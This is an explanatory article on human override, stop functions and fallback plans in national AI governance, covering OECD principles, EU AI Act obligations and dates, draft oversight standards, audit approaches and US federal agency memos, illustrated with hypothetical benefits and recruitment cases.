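# Human Override and Fallback Plans in National AI Governance Frameworks

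## What are human overrides and fallback plans?

A human override is a person's power to disregard, replace or reverse a particular output or decision of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A fallback plan sets out what happens when such a system fails or someone switches it off. The plan may call for a manual process, a backup system or, for a machine that moves, a safe stop. Both ideas now appear in laws, ethics guidelines and official recommendations in many countries, mainly for systems whose mistakes can harm people's finances, liberty or health.

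A country's rules on human overrides and fallback plans are rarely all in one document. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) treats a national approach as a portfolio of statutes, executive orders, strategies, budgets and voluntary guidance, which an evaluator reads together as they stood on a stated date. A portfolio may therefore include both a binding rule, whose breach has a legal or administrative consequence, and advisory guidance on the same point that carries no penalty of its own. The word "override" can also mean correcting one answer or turning off a machine, and this ambiguity causes much of the difficulty in comparing countries.

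### Four powers that policy texts merge

Suppose a public agency that pays housing benefit has bought an AI model to score every claim for likely fraud. The model suspends payment on the highest-scoring claims until a caseworker has looked at the file.

In a human override, a person reverses a decision made by an AI system. For example, a model stops a claimant's payment because it has matched her bank account to a second claim. A caseworker sees that two sisters share a flat and an account, clears the flag and releases the payment. The override corrects that one decision but doesn't change the model, so it will also flag the next pair of sisters who share an account.

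Now suppose a faulty data update leads the model to flag 3,000 claims on a Monday morning instead of the usual 150. The supervisor cannot realistically override them one at a time and needs a stop function, a control that lets a person using or supervising the system halt it. The 3,000 suspensions may stay in force after the model stops, so the agency also needs a safe state, a condition in which the halted system does no further harm. Here that probably means releasing the suspended payments while staff check the claims. Somebody has to decide this in advance, because it trades the risk of paying some fraudsters against the risk of leaving households without rent money.

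A shutdown order is a government's command to a model's provider to stop running, training or offering the model. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or places it on the market. An agency that uses the model for housing benefit is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its own work. The order may respond to a danger unrelated to housing benefit, but the agency still loses the model along with every other customer, even though it may have done nothing wrong and had no warning.

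In the last two cases claims keep arriving, and the fallback plan has to deal with them. The agency might return to the simple rules it used before, have staff check a random sample, or pay every claim below a certain sum for a fortnight. Besides a stop button, all these options require staff who still know how to assess a claim, records they can open without the vendor's software, and legal authority to pay without a score. The plan also affects whether anyone will press the button, because a supervisor who knows that halting the model means halting the payments has a good reason to let it run.

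Research on oversight draws some of these lines, though not all. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when its operation creates risk. Their interventions run from correcting an output, through halting a process, to retraining or redesigning the system. They sort the work into layers:

- In real-time oversight, a person halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient.
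- In systemic oversight, developers watch results over many cases and retrain or redesign the system.
- In compliance oversight, an officer enforces legal or contractual duties, for instance by requiring the developers to retrain a hospital's model.

The layers matter to the benefits agency because a caseworker reviewing one file cannot see that the model flags one ethnic group twice as often as another, which is visible only in the aggregate data. But the scheme still puts halting and overriding together in the real-time layer, and it leaves a government's shutdown order to the wider legal setting.

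Gaube and colleagues require that an overseer understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. An organisation that assigns responsibility without control creates an illusion of human control. They also require that, in a handover, the people taking over from a system that has failed or reached the limit of its competence be aware enough of the situation to take control safely. A fallback plan that relies on staff who have not handled an ordinary claim for three years would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

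Human review starts when the person affected by an automated decision asks someone to reconsider it, whereas staff initiate an override.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy documents often describe the human role with three phrases from engineering. All three appear in *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that the European Commission set up. The Commission defined them in a footnote to its accompanying policy paper, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

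Human in the loop means that a person intervenes in every decision cycle of the system, which the European Commission thought "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". Human on the loop means that people can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system in operation. Human in command is the broader capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic and social effects, and to decide when and how to use it. This can include choosing not to use the system, setting how much discretion staff keep, or making sure that someone can override the system's decisions.

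In the benefits agency, a caseworker in the loop would approve each suspension before it took effect. A supervisor on the loop would let the model suspend payments, watch the daily figures and step in when they looked odd. The agency's director, in command, would decide whether to use a fraud model and for which benefits.

Older work on military drones separates the first two more plainly. The US National Academies, in a chapter on autonomous vehicles, distinguish "management by consent", in which the system makes a decision and asks the operator to approve it, from "management by exemption", in which it informs the operator and starts carrying out the decision. The difference matters when the operator does nothing. If the caseworker is off sick, the claimant keeps receiving money under management by consent but loses it under management by exemption.

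Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, tie an agency's choice of oversight model to risk. They would keep people in the loop for high- and medium-risk uses, where real-time judgement can prevent harm, and on the loop for low-risk ones. In their account, human in command gives people final authority over a system's objectives, as in defence or public policy. They use financial fraud detection as an example of on-the-loop oversight, because periodic intervention can reduce the risk without slowing operations.

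This probably does not carry over to benefits. A bank's false alarm may only mean a phone call for the customer, while a false alarm at the benefits agency can leave a family unable to pay its rent. Kandikatla and Radeljić themselves first classify a use by its effect on well-being, safety and legal duties, so what a flag triggers matters more than the label "fraud detection". On that test, a model that suspends payments looks like a case for a person in the loop, but a model that only moves a file up the caseworker's pile might not be.

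The definitions also vary between authors. The European Commission defined being on the loop as intervening in design and monitoring operation, while Kandikatla and Radeljić also include stepping in while the system runs. A rule that used the phrase without defining it would leave unclear whether anyone had to be able to stop a live decision. All three phrases describe a person's relationship to a working system, and none covers what happens to the service once that person has switched the system off.

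### From "fallback plan" to "decommissioned"

The expert group published its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a draft released the previous December had received more than 500 comments. The guidelines contain seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The loop terms appear under the first, human agency and oversight. The fallback plan appears under the second, technical robustness and safety, in a passage headed "fallback plan and general safety", so a reader who reads only the oversight requirement will miss it.

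The European Commission's summary describes the guidelines as non-binding and as creating no new legal obligations, even though it says AI systems "must ensure a fall-back plan in case of problems". Existing European Union (EU) law on matters such as safety and personal data already reflected some of the requirements. A trial of the accompanying checklist ran in the second half of 2019, and a final version that developers and deployers could use to assess themselves followed in July 2020. The Commission also added a principle that later laws could build on: the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

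The second text is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, whose principles are known as the OECD AI Principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a forum of mostly wealthy countries, and its Council adopted the Recommendation in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Ministers revised it on 3 May 2024, partly to address systems that threaten undue harm or show undesired behaviour. Under principle 1.4(b), mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that such systems "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed".

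Repairing a system means changing it and keeping it. Decommissioning means retiring it, which under the OECD's definition of the AI lifecycle can be decided at any point while the system is operating. "Overridden" is unclear because its object is the system, not an output. It could cover a caseworker who clears a flag, a supervisor who halts the model, or both. The background note before the principle describes the aim as override, repair or decommissioning "by human interaction", but the principle itself omits those words, so an automatic cut-out might satisfy it. Principle 1.2(b) separately calls for a "capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse.

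The 2024 wording is more specific about ending or changing a system's operation than the 2019 guidelines' summary, but it omits fallback plans. No principle in the Recommendation calls for a substitute service once a system is no longer in use.

The two documents have similar legal status. OECD Recommendations are political commitments that adhering governments are expected to do their best to fulfil. They are not legally binding, unlike OECD Decisions, which bind all members except those that abstain. The main follow-up is a report to the Council within five years of the revision and at least every ten years after that.

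### Five questions for any provision

Because strong verbs turn up in weak documents, it helps to put the same questions to every provision.

1. **Whom does it bind?** A duty on the provider to build a stop function does not oblige the deployer to put a trained person next to it.
2. **Which systems does it cover?** Stricter duties often apply only to high-risk systems, those that a law singles out because of their use. South Korea says "high-impact", and has a separate class for "high-performance" AI with different duties.
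3. **What must be possible?** The verb needs matching to one of the four powers. "Intervene" and "oversee" may not include stopping anything, and "stop" does not include carrying on by other means.
4. **From what date?** A law can be in force years before a particular duty in it applies. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and a regulation of 2026 moved the dates for several of its high-risk obligations.
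5. **What follows a breach?** Even a statute may carry no fine. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, for instance, relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure.

Principle 1.4(b) of the OECD Recommendation says that it should be possible to override, repair and safely decommission AI systems "as appropriate". It covers all AI systems and addresses adhering governments and everyone who plays an active part in an AI system's lifecycle. The principle is not binding, has no compliance date other than the date of the revision, and carries no penalty for a breach, so it is much weaker than its verbs alone suggest.

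### Putting numbers on the wording

Prabhakar and colleagues have tried to turn this kind of reading into a scoring method. Their August 2026 framework is meant for China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU as a comparator. It has 25 criteria in five categories. Evaluators score each sub-criterion from 1 to 5 and tie each score to a cited provision. Two of the scales directly concern overrides.

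| Score | 3.4 Override and deactivation | 8.4 Legal status and force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mention of override, intervention or deactivation | A strategy, white paper or other text with no legal obligations |
| 2 | Mechanisms hinted at, without clear definition | Voluntary guidelines or a code that nobody can directly enforce |
| 3 | Mechanisms for some critical situations, but incomplete across override and shutdown, or hard to reach | Softer tools such as procurement conditions, or binding rules for a narrow field |
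| 4 | Clear override and emergency shutdown for most critical situations, with reasonable access | A binding regulation or executive order with established consequences |
| 5 | Robust, documented and accessible override and emergency shutdown for all relevant situations | A broad statute with strong enforcement powers and penalties |

An evaluator picks the highest description that the evidence supports as a whole. The numbers only show order, so the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. If the available documents don't show whether a provision exists, the evaluator marks the item "not scorable" rather than 1. The OECD principle would probably score 2 on both scales.

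The most useful feature of the design is that it keeps the scales separate. Prabhakar and colleagues illustrate 8.4 by giving the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act a 5 each, and Singapore's detailed but voluntary Model AI Governance Framework a 2. They stress that the scores measure only legal force, and that Singapore's guidance can describe a practice more clearly than a broadly worded statute does. Neither scale covers the fourth reading question, so a statute whose key duties start next year can receive a 5 for force today.

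These scores are examples. Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet scored any complete national portfolio, and they leave that to later work with several independent evaluators. Nor do they give any country a score on 3.4. When national totals do arrive, they will reveal little about overrides. Under the default weights, each category counts for a fifth of the total, and criteria and sub-criteria share their parent's weight equally. Item 3.4 is one of four sub-criteria, under one of five criteria, in one of five categories:

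1/5 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/100

A country that went from having no stop function to a perfect score on item 3.4 would raise its overall score by 0.04 points on the five-point scale. Item 8.4 has a slightly lower weight, 1/120, because its category has six criteria.

Scale 3.4 also combines override and deactivation in one score, so a 3 could mean good overrides with no off switch or the reverse. It covers what human operators can do, so it leaves out government orders to companies.

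Continuity of service is covered less well. The first thirteen criteria include all those on safety, human oversight, containment, enforceability and the AI lifecycle, but none of their sub-criteria tests whether a service can continue after a shutdown. Three sub-criteria cover related issues. Item 4.3 covers emergency protocols, but these are for when the measures containing a dangerous system fail. Item 12.5 covers decommissioning, and its top score mentions data retention and system retirement. Item 5.2 is probably the closest to the benefits agency's situation after a shutdown order because it covers disruption in the supply of AI hardware, software, data and vendors, although its higher scores go to countries that build up domestic capacity.

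In describing the framework, Prabhakar and colleagues write that infrastructure resilience includes whether critical services can continue, but the two sub-criteria under that heading concern adapting governance to new technology and securing the supply chain. A country could still earn a 5 on 3.4 if its benefits agencies could all halt a fraud model within a second but could not pay anyone the next morning.

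## What does the EU AI Act require, and from when?

The EU's AI Act gives more legal force to stopping a system than to carrying on without it. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can override and halt them. Article 15 mentions backup plans only as one way to make a system robust. Article 26 covers the deployer's duties, and Article 99 sets the fines. As of December 2026, the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, because an amending act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

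A system can be high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess, as with many medical devices. Or its purpose may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. The housing-benefit fraud model would probably be high-risk under Annex III.

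### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 is a rule about design. Providers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and the oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It serves partly as a backstop, for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements on matters such as data and accuracy. Under paragraph 4, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

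- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

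The 2026 amendments left this wording alone.

Point (d) covers human override and point (e) covers the stop function, whereas the OECD Recommendation uses the single word "overridden" for both powers. Point (d) also lets a caseworker decide, before there is any output, not to use the model in a case at all. Its last three verbs, "disregard, override or reverse", differ in reach. A clerk can disregard a score by ignoring it, but reversing it may mean undoing something that has already taken effect, such as a refusal letter. Because the Act joins the verbs with "or", a provider could argue that a system offering only the weakest of them complies.

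The Act does not define "safe state". Halting may be enough for software that only ranks files, but halting some machines is itself dangerous. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), uses a smart insulin pump as a running example in its non-binding guide to Article 14. A pump that stops can hurt a diabetic patient as badly as one that gives the wrong dose, so its safe state would have to be something like a fixed background dose and an alarm. AESIA considers points (d) and (e) decisive for how much oversight people actually have. Under (e), it accepts a mechanism for deactivating the system, an associated procedure, or both.

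Point (b) is the least demanding of the five, because an overseer can be aware of automation bias and still suffer from it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require only awareness when it could regulate the risk of bias directly. They also argue that, by focusing on providers, the Act does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. They have a good point about context, because a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides whether the person reading it has twenty seconds or ten minutes for each file.

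Paragraph 3 divides the work of oversight between the provider and the deployer. The provider must identify the oversight measures before the system goes on sale. It may build them into the system, where technically feasible, choose measures suitable for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so they vary between products.

Readers of Article 14 disagree about whether it requires a person to be present. AESIA holds that someone must be present at some point in the process. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, an economic model of liability for AI errors, argues that the article requires only that a person be able to override the system. The wording supports Bauer, since Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, while Article 26 requires the deployer to assign someone to do it. Bauer adds that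 a regulator will struggle to verify that a person is able to override the system. It can observe that an organisation assigned and trained someone, but this is poor evidence that the person could overturn a bad result.

### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The Act defines this as covering systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). One example is a camera system that checks faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

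Under paragraph 4, which lists the five abilities, an output can take effect if the overseer does nothing. Paragraph 5 instead requires humans in the loop, since a match has no effect until two people have acted.

The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law deems it disproportionate. A police force cannot exempt itself without such a law. But these are the fields in which authorities have most reason to use the technology, and in which a mistaken match can lead to someone being detained or denied refuge. How much paragraph 5 protects people in practice will depend heavily on what national parliaments decide.

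### Why the fallback duty is weaker

Article 15(4) is the closest the Act comes to a general rule on fallback plans for high-risk systems. It requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether in the systems themselves or in their surroundings, and requires technical and organisational measures to support this. Robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which "may include backup or fail-safe plans".

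The Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient but doesn't require a backup plan. Redundancy is an optional way to achieve robustness, and a backup plan is an optional part of redundancy. A provider can therefore comply without any backup by checking inputs carefully and catching errors early. Article 14(4) is also qualified, but it expects overseers to be able to override and stop the system by default, so a provider has to justify departing from it. No such justification is needed for leaving out a backup plan if the system is robust without one.

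Article 15(4) concerns whether the AI system keeps working properly, while the benefits agency's fallback plan concerns whether the agency can still pay claimants when the system is off. A provider could install a backup server that takes over when the first one fails, but this would not help an agency that had switched off both because the model was wrong.

Backup plans are optional under the Act, but for some systems a backup may be the only way to be "as resilient as possible", which would make it compulsory in practice. The safe state in Article 14(4)(e) is also a small compulsory fallback, though it covers only the moment of stopping. Even so, the binding law is oddly weaker on fallback plans than the European Commission's non-binding 2019 summary, which uses "must" where the law uses "may".

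### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters most for overrides, because a trained recruiter who needs a manager's permission to reject a score does not really have the override power that the provider built in. Deployers may organise their own staff and resources as they choose when they carry out the provider's measures.

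The amending regulation weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4. All providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support its development. According to its recitals, the old duty burdened smaller companies in particular. The requirement to train the people who oversee high-risk systems is separate and stricter.

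Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay. VDE, a German engineering association, lists suspension among the deployer's oversight tasks, along with following the instructions and checking that input data are relevant. The Act therefore gives people a way to stop the system and also obliges the deployer to use it. It doesn't add a duty to prepare for the consequences, so an organisation can comply with the duty to suspend and still have no other way to do the work.

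### From breach to fine

Article 14 carries no penalty of its own, but Article 99(4) allows fines for providers that breach Article 16. Article 16 makes providers responsible for ensuring that their systems meet the requirements for high-risk AI, including Articles 14 and 15. Article 99(4) also allows fines for deployers that breach Article 26.

The maximum fine in both cases is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower amount applies. A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a small software company with a turnover of €20 million up to €600,000. When setting a fine, national authorities have to consider factors such as the gravity and duration of the breach, whether it was negligent, and what the company did to limit the harm. Each member state also decides whether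 and how much its public bodies can be fined, so a benefits agency might pay nothing for a breach that could get a retailer fined.

An authority may care more about removing the danger than about imposing a fine. It can require a company to correct a system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's text, a recall can include disabling a system that customers already use. Those customers would then need a fallback plan, which the Act does not require them to write.

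### One recruitment tool

Suppose a vendor sells software that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and a supermarket chain uses it to fill warehouse jobs. The software automatically rejects any application that scores below 40. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview names CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high-risk AI. If the Act's duties applied today, the two companies would need roughly the following.

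| | Vendor (provider) | Supermarket chain (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the tool | Instructions that state its accuracy and known weaknesses | Recruiters with the training to recognise those weaknesses |
| Automation bias | Warnings, and preferably a way to test reviewers | Enough time for each file, and training |
| Override | A control that reinstates a rejected applicant | Recruiters with authority to use it |
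| Stop function | A control that halts scoring and holds unsent rejections | Someone on duty who knows when to use it |
| Work after a stop | A resilient system, with backup as an option | No express duty to have a manual process |
| When harm appears | Investigation and correction | Suspension, and notice to the vendor and the authority |
| Records | Automatic logging | Logs kept for at least six months, and notice to applicants that the tool is in use |

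Suppose an update makes the tool mark down applicants with gaps in their employment, many of them women returning from parental leave. A recruiter notices a few strong candidates among the rejections and reinstates them, which is an override. A supervisor sees the wider pattern in the weekly figures and stops the tool while 900 rejections are still in the queue. If those rejections go out anyway, the tool has hardly halted in a safe state, so the vendor should have designed the stop to hold them.

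The chain then has reason to think that the tool discriminates even when staff follow the instructions, so it must suspend use and notify the vendor and the authority. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so the case may also count as one, which would bring further reporting duties. Reversing the rejections already sent is harder, because someone has to reopen those applications. Applicants who want to demand this themselves must rely on other law, mainly Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation.

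Meanwhile, the chain can have recruiters read new applications or close the vacancies for a month. The AI Act does not require one over the other, which may be tolerable for warehouse jobs.

The division of duties between vendor and employer can also shift. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. An employer that adapted a general-purpose chatbot to sort CVs could become responsible for the stop function as well as for the person who uses it. A vendor cannot avoid these duties by prohibiting recruitment use in its terms of service if its sales material shows customers how to use the product for recruitment.

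### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The regulation that changed these dates, dated 8 July 2026, took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of them. Its recitals attribute the change mainly to delays in the technical standards and in the national arrangements for governing the system and assessing products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates.

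| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The chapter on penalties, including Article 99 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, without the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14, 15 and 26 for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for AI in regulated products under Annex I |

The penalties in Article 99 already apply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, but nobody can be penalised for failures of oversight until December 2027, because Articles 14 and 26 do not apply before then. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the amendment did not suspend duties that already applied, including those for general-purpose models.

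Some products will also not be fully covered by the AI Act's requirements after the 2028 date. Articles 14, 15 and 26 do not apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, which include cars and aircraft, so the EU has to act through each product's own legislation. For products in Section A, the amended Act allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 where product law protects people at least as well. The Commission must adopt measures specifying these cases by 2 August 2027. The rules on human override for a medical device may therefore be partly in the AI Act and partly in product law.

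Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly after it. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026, and the Commission's draft guidelines still give that date, but the amendment tied it to the new application dates. If the vendor launches its recruitment tool in October 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the duties in Articles 14 and 15 may never apply to it. The exemption covers all "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the supermarket chain would also be exempt from Article 26 for that tool.

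Much then depends on what counts as a significant change, which the Act's recitals equate with "substantial modification". The Act defines that term by reference to what the provider foresaw in its initial conformity assessment, but an older tool will often have had no such assessment. A vendor that retrains its model every month could dispute at length which update brought the model under the law. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The deadline for certain large EU databases is the end of that year.

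### Unfinished standards and guidelines

Article 14 doesn't specify what an adequate stop function looks like. The EU leaves such detail to harmonised standards. If a provider follows a standard whose reference has been published in the Official Journal, its system is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. European Parliament Research reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025.

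The Commission announced the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It covers quality management and does not settle what Article 14 requires. A standard on human oversight exists only as a draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published it for comment on 7 August 2026 as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). When AESIA wrote its guide in December 2025, it still expected oversight to share a standard with logging and transparency.

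The draft's structure suggests answers to some questions the Act leaves open. It has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, which would make it harder for a provider to offer only one of them. Another requirement covers the transition to a safe state. The draft sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also deals with how quickly a person has to react and what to do when real-time intervention is technically impossible. For biometric identification, it covers ways to keep the reviewers independent of each other. It has no clause devoted to continuing the service once the system has stopped.

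Comments on the German edition closed on 7 October 2026, and DIN charged at least €105.20 for the draft. Access to this work has become an issue because standards of this kind will largely decide what the legal duty means in practice. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission on 27 November to make the process more open.

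The Commission's guidelines are also incomplete. The Commission published a draft on classification in May 2026, took comments until 23 June, and does not seem to have finalised it by early December. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It covers only whether a system is high-risk, and guidelines on complying with the requirements, including Article 14, are to follow.

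The classification draft does affect overrides in one respect, which is whether a provider can take its product out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. Bauer reports that the draft rules this out where the reviewer cannot in fact overturn the output, which suggests that a reviewer with real power might make a difference. The legal blog Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026) reads the draft much more broadly: adding a person never takes a system out of the high-risk category, because it does not change the system's purpose. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, likewise tells employers that a tool that materially influences hiring may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

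The broader reading is safer because it follows the draft's wording. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but the exemption depends on what the system does. A reviewer's power to overturn the output matters later, when an authority checks whether the system complies with Article 14(4)(d). If the supermarket's recruiters could not reinstate a rejected applicant, the tool would still be high-risk and would also violate Article 14(4)(d).

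### Checklists or experiments

Even if the vendor and the chain have everything in the table, an inspector still has to find out whether the oversight is "effective", the word used in Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between two approaches. It is a workshop position paper and reports no trial of either.

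The cheap way to audit compliance with Article 14 is to use a checklist. The auditor confirms, for example, that the system has a stop button, that the overseer has had training, and that someone has told the overseer about automation bias. Auditors already examine software in a similar way, and a small company can afford it. But a company could pass every item even if its recruiter approves each rejection without reading it. A longer list may not solve this, because auditors could keep adding items, from the skills an overseer needs to the number of hours they can work before their attention fades. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the checks.

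The alternative is to test overseers at work. They monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, step in when necessary and override the decisions they should. Researchers can also compare designs, for example by giving two groups different explanations of the same scores. This measures the outcome the law is meant to produce, but it requires specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a result from hiring may not apply to medicine. A software update or a change of staff could also make the result out of date.

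Measuring the detection rate precisely takes many planted cases, which adds to the work. If the chain plants 20 wrongly rejected applicants among the files and a recruiter catches 18, the measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The recruiter might be missing almost a third of the errors or hardly any. With 200 planted cases and 180 catches, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%. Few employers will want their recruiters to spend days on invented applicants, and even fewer will repeat the test for every recruiter.

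Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if it gives no clear answer. AESIA's guide recommends something close to a compromise between the two methods, a "forced error" mode built into the system to test whether its users rely on it too much. An employer could use this mode to run small tests during ordinary work and accumulate results over time. The employer would have to make sure that no planted error reached a real applicant and that recruiters did not learn to spot the errors.

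Neither method works well for some requirements. Experiments score people against a right answer, but there may be no answer on fairness that everyone accepts, because several mathematical definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its form of oversight was the best available. The lack of standards could also deter cautious small businesses from using AI at all.

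The draft European standard has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. If the testing clause is kept in the final version, a vendor relying on the standard would have to do more than print a warning. Langer and colleagues' question would then become a practical one about who runs the test, how many people take it, and what score is good enough.

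## What must governments do when they use AI themselves?

The EU AI Act covers both public bodies and companies. A government can also set AI rules for its own agencies without regulating anyone else, as the United States and Canada have done. US agencies must stop using a high-impact system that fails a set of minimum practices. Canadian departments must leave the final decision to a person when a system is in the top two of four impact levels. In the UK and Australia, the compulsory rules mostly cover records and responsibility, and human control is largely left to non-binding advice.

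### Orders from the budget office

In the US, the orders come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which carries out the president's policies for running the federal government and issues memoranda that agencies must follow. Its authority over their use of AI comes from two laws in which Congress directed it to issue guidance: the AI in Government Act, passed in 2020, and the Advancing American AI Act, passed two years later. Older law lets it set binding policy on government information technology. OMB explained this authority in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its reply to 208 public comments on a draft memo. One commenter had doubted that OMB could make an agency stop using AI at all.

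Other commenters asked OMB to make an agency's budget depend on compliance. OMB declined to commit to this in advance, noting that the statutes do not mention such a penalty. An agency that breaches the rules therefore loses the use of the system but faces no fine. The memo in force since 2025 also includes a disclaimer that it creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a claimant who loses a payment probably cannot rely on it in court, though other law may help.

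Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that a companion memo on procurement requires contracts for high-impact AI to ensure compliance with the same minimum practices. A vendor that wants to sell to federal agencies may therefore have to build in the controls those agencies need, even though no statute requires it.

Friedler and Selbst call these memos "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into steps an agency can take. By 2024 agencies had reported more than two thousand uses of AI, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to estimating veterans' risk of suicide. No central office could write a rule for each use, or know enough medicine and ecology to check the results. OMB's requirements are therefore mostly about procedure, and they leave agencies to judge what oversight is suitable.

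The memos do not apply to AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. Commenters feared that an agency could use a minor security purpose to exempt an immigration or policing tool. OMB replied that federal law limits which systems qualify as national security systems, and that the president's order had already excluded those systems.

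### How a fallback became an appeal

The US text began as a white paper, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. It set out five nonbinding principles for protecting the public from automated systems. Under the fifth, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", people should get prompt attention from a human through a "fallback and escalation system" if the automated system failed or produced an error, or if they wanted to contest its effect on them.

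In October 2023 President Biden ordered OMB to set minimum practices for government AI that affects rights or safety, drawing partly on the Blueprint. OMB did so in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, which turned parts of the Blueprint into conditions for using AI. Agencies had to meet these conditions by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI. The draft had set a deadline of 1 August, which many commenters thought was too soon.

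Friedler and Selbst compare the two documents and find that M-24-10 reuses whole phrases from the Blueprint, including "fallback and escalation system". The phrase covers much less in M-24-10, where it applies when a person wants to appeal or contest the AI's negative impact. The clause omits the Blueprint's other two triggers, failure and error. If the housing-benefit agency were a US federal one and its fraud model crashed, the Blueprint would call for staff to take over. The corresponding clause of M-24-10 would help only claimants who had a decision to appeal.

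A different clause did more to keep services running when an AI system was shut down, although it did not mention shutdowns. For AI that affected people's rights, agencies had to maintain a convenient way to opt out in favour of a human alternative, where practicable. An agency that offers this alternative every day has to keep a manual process and people who can run it, and both are also available when the system is off.

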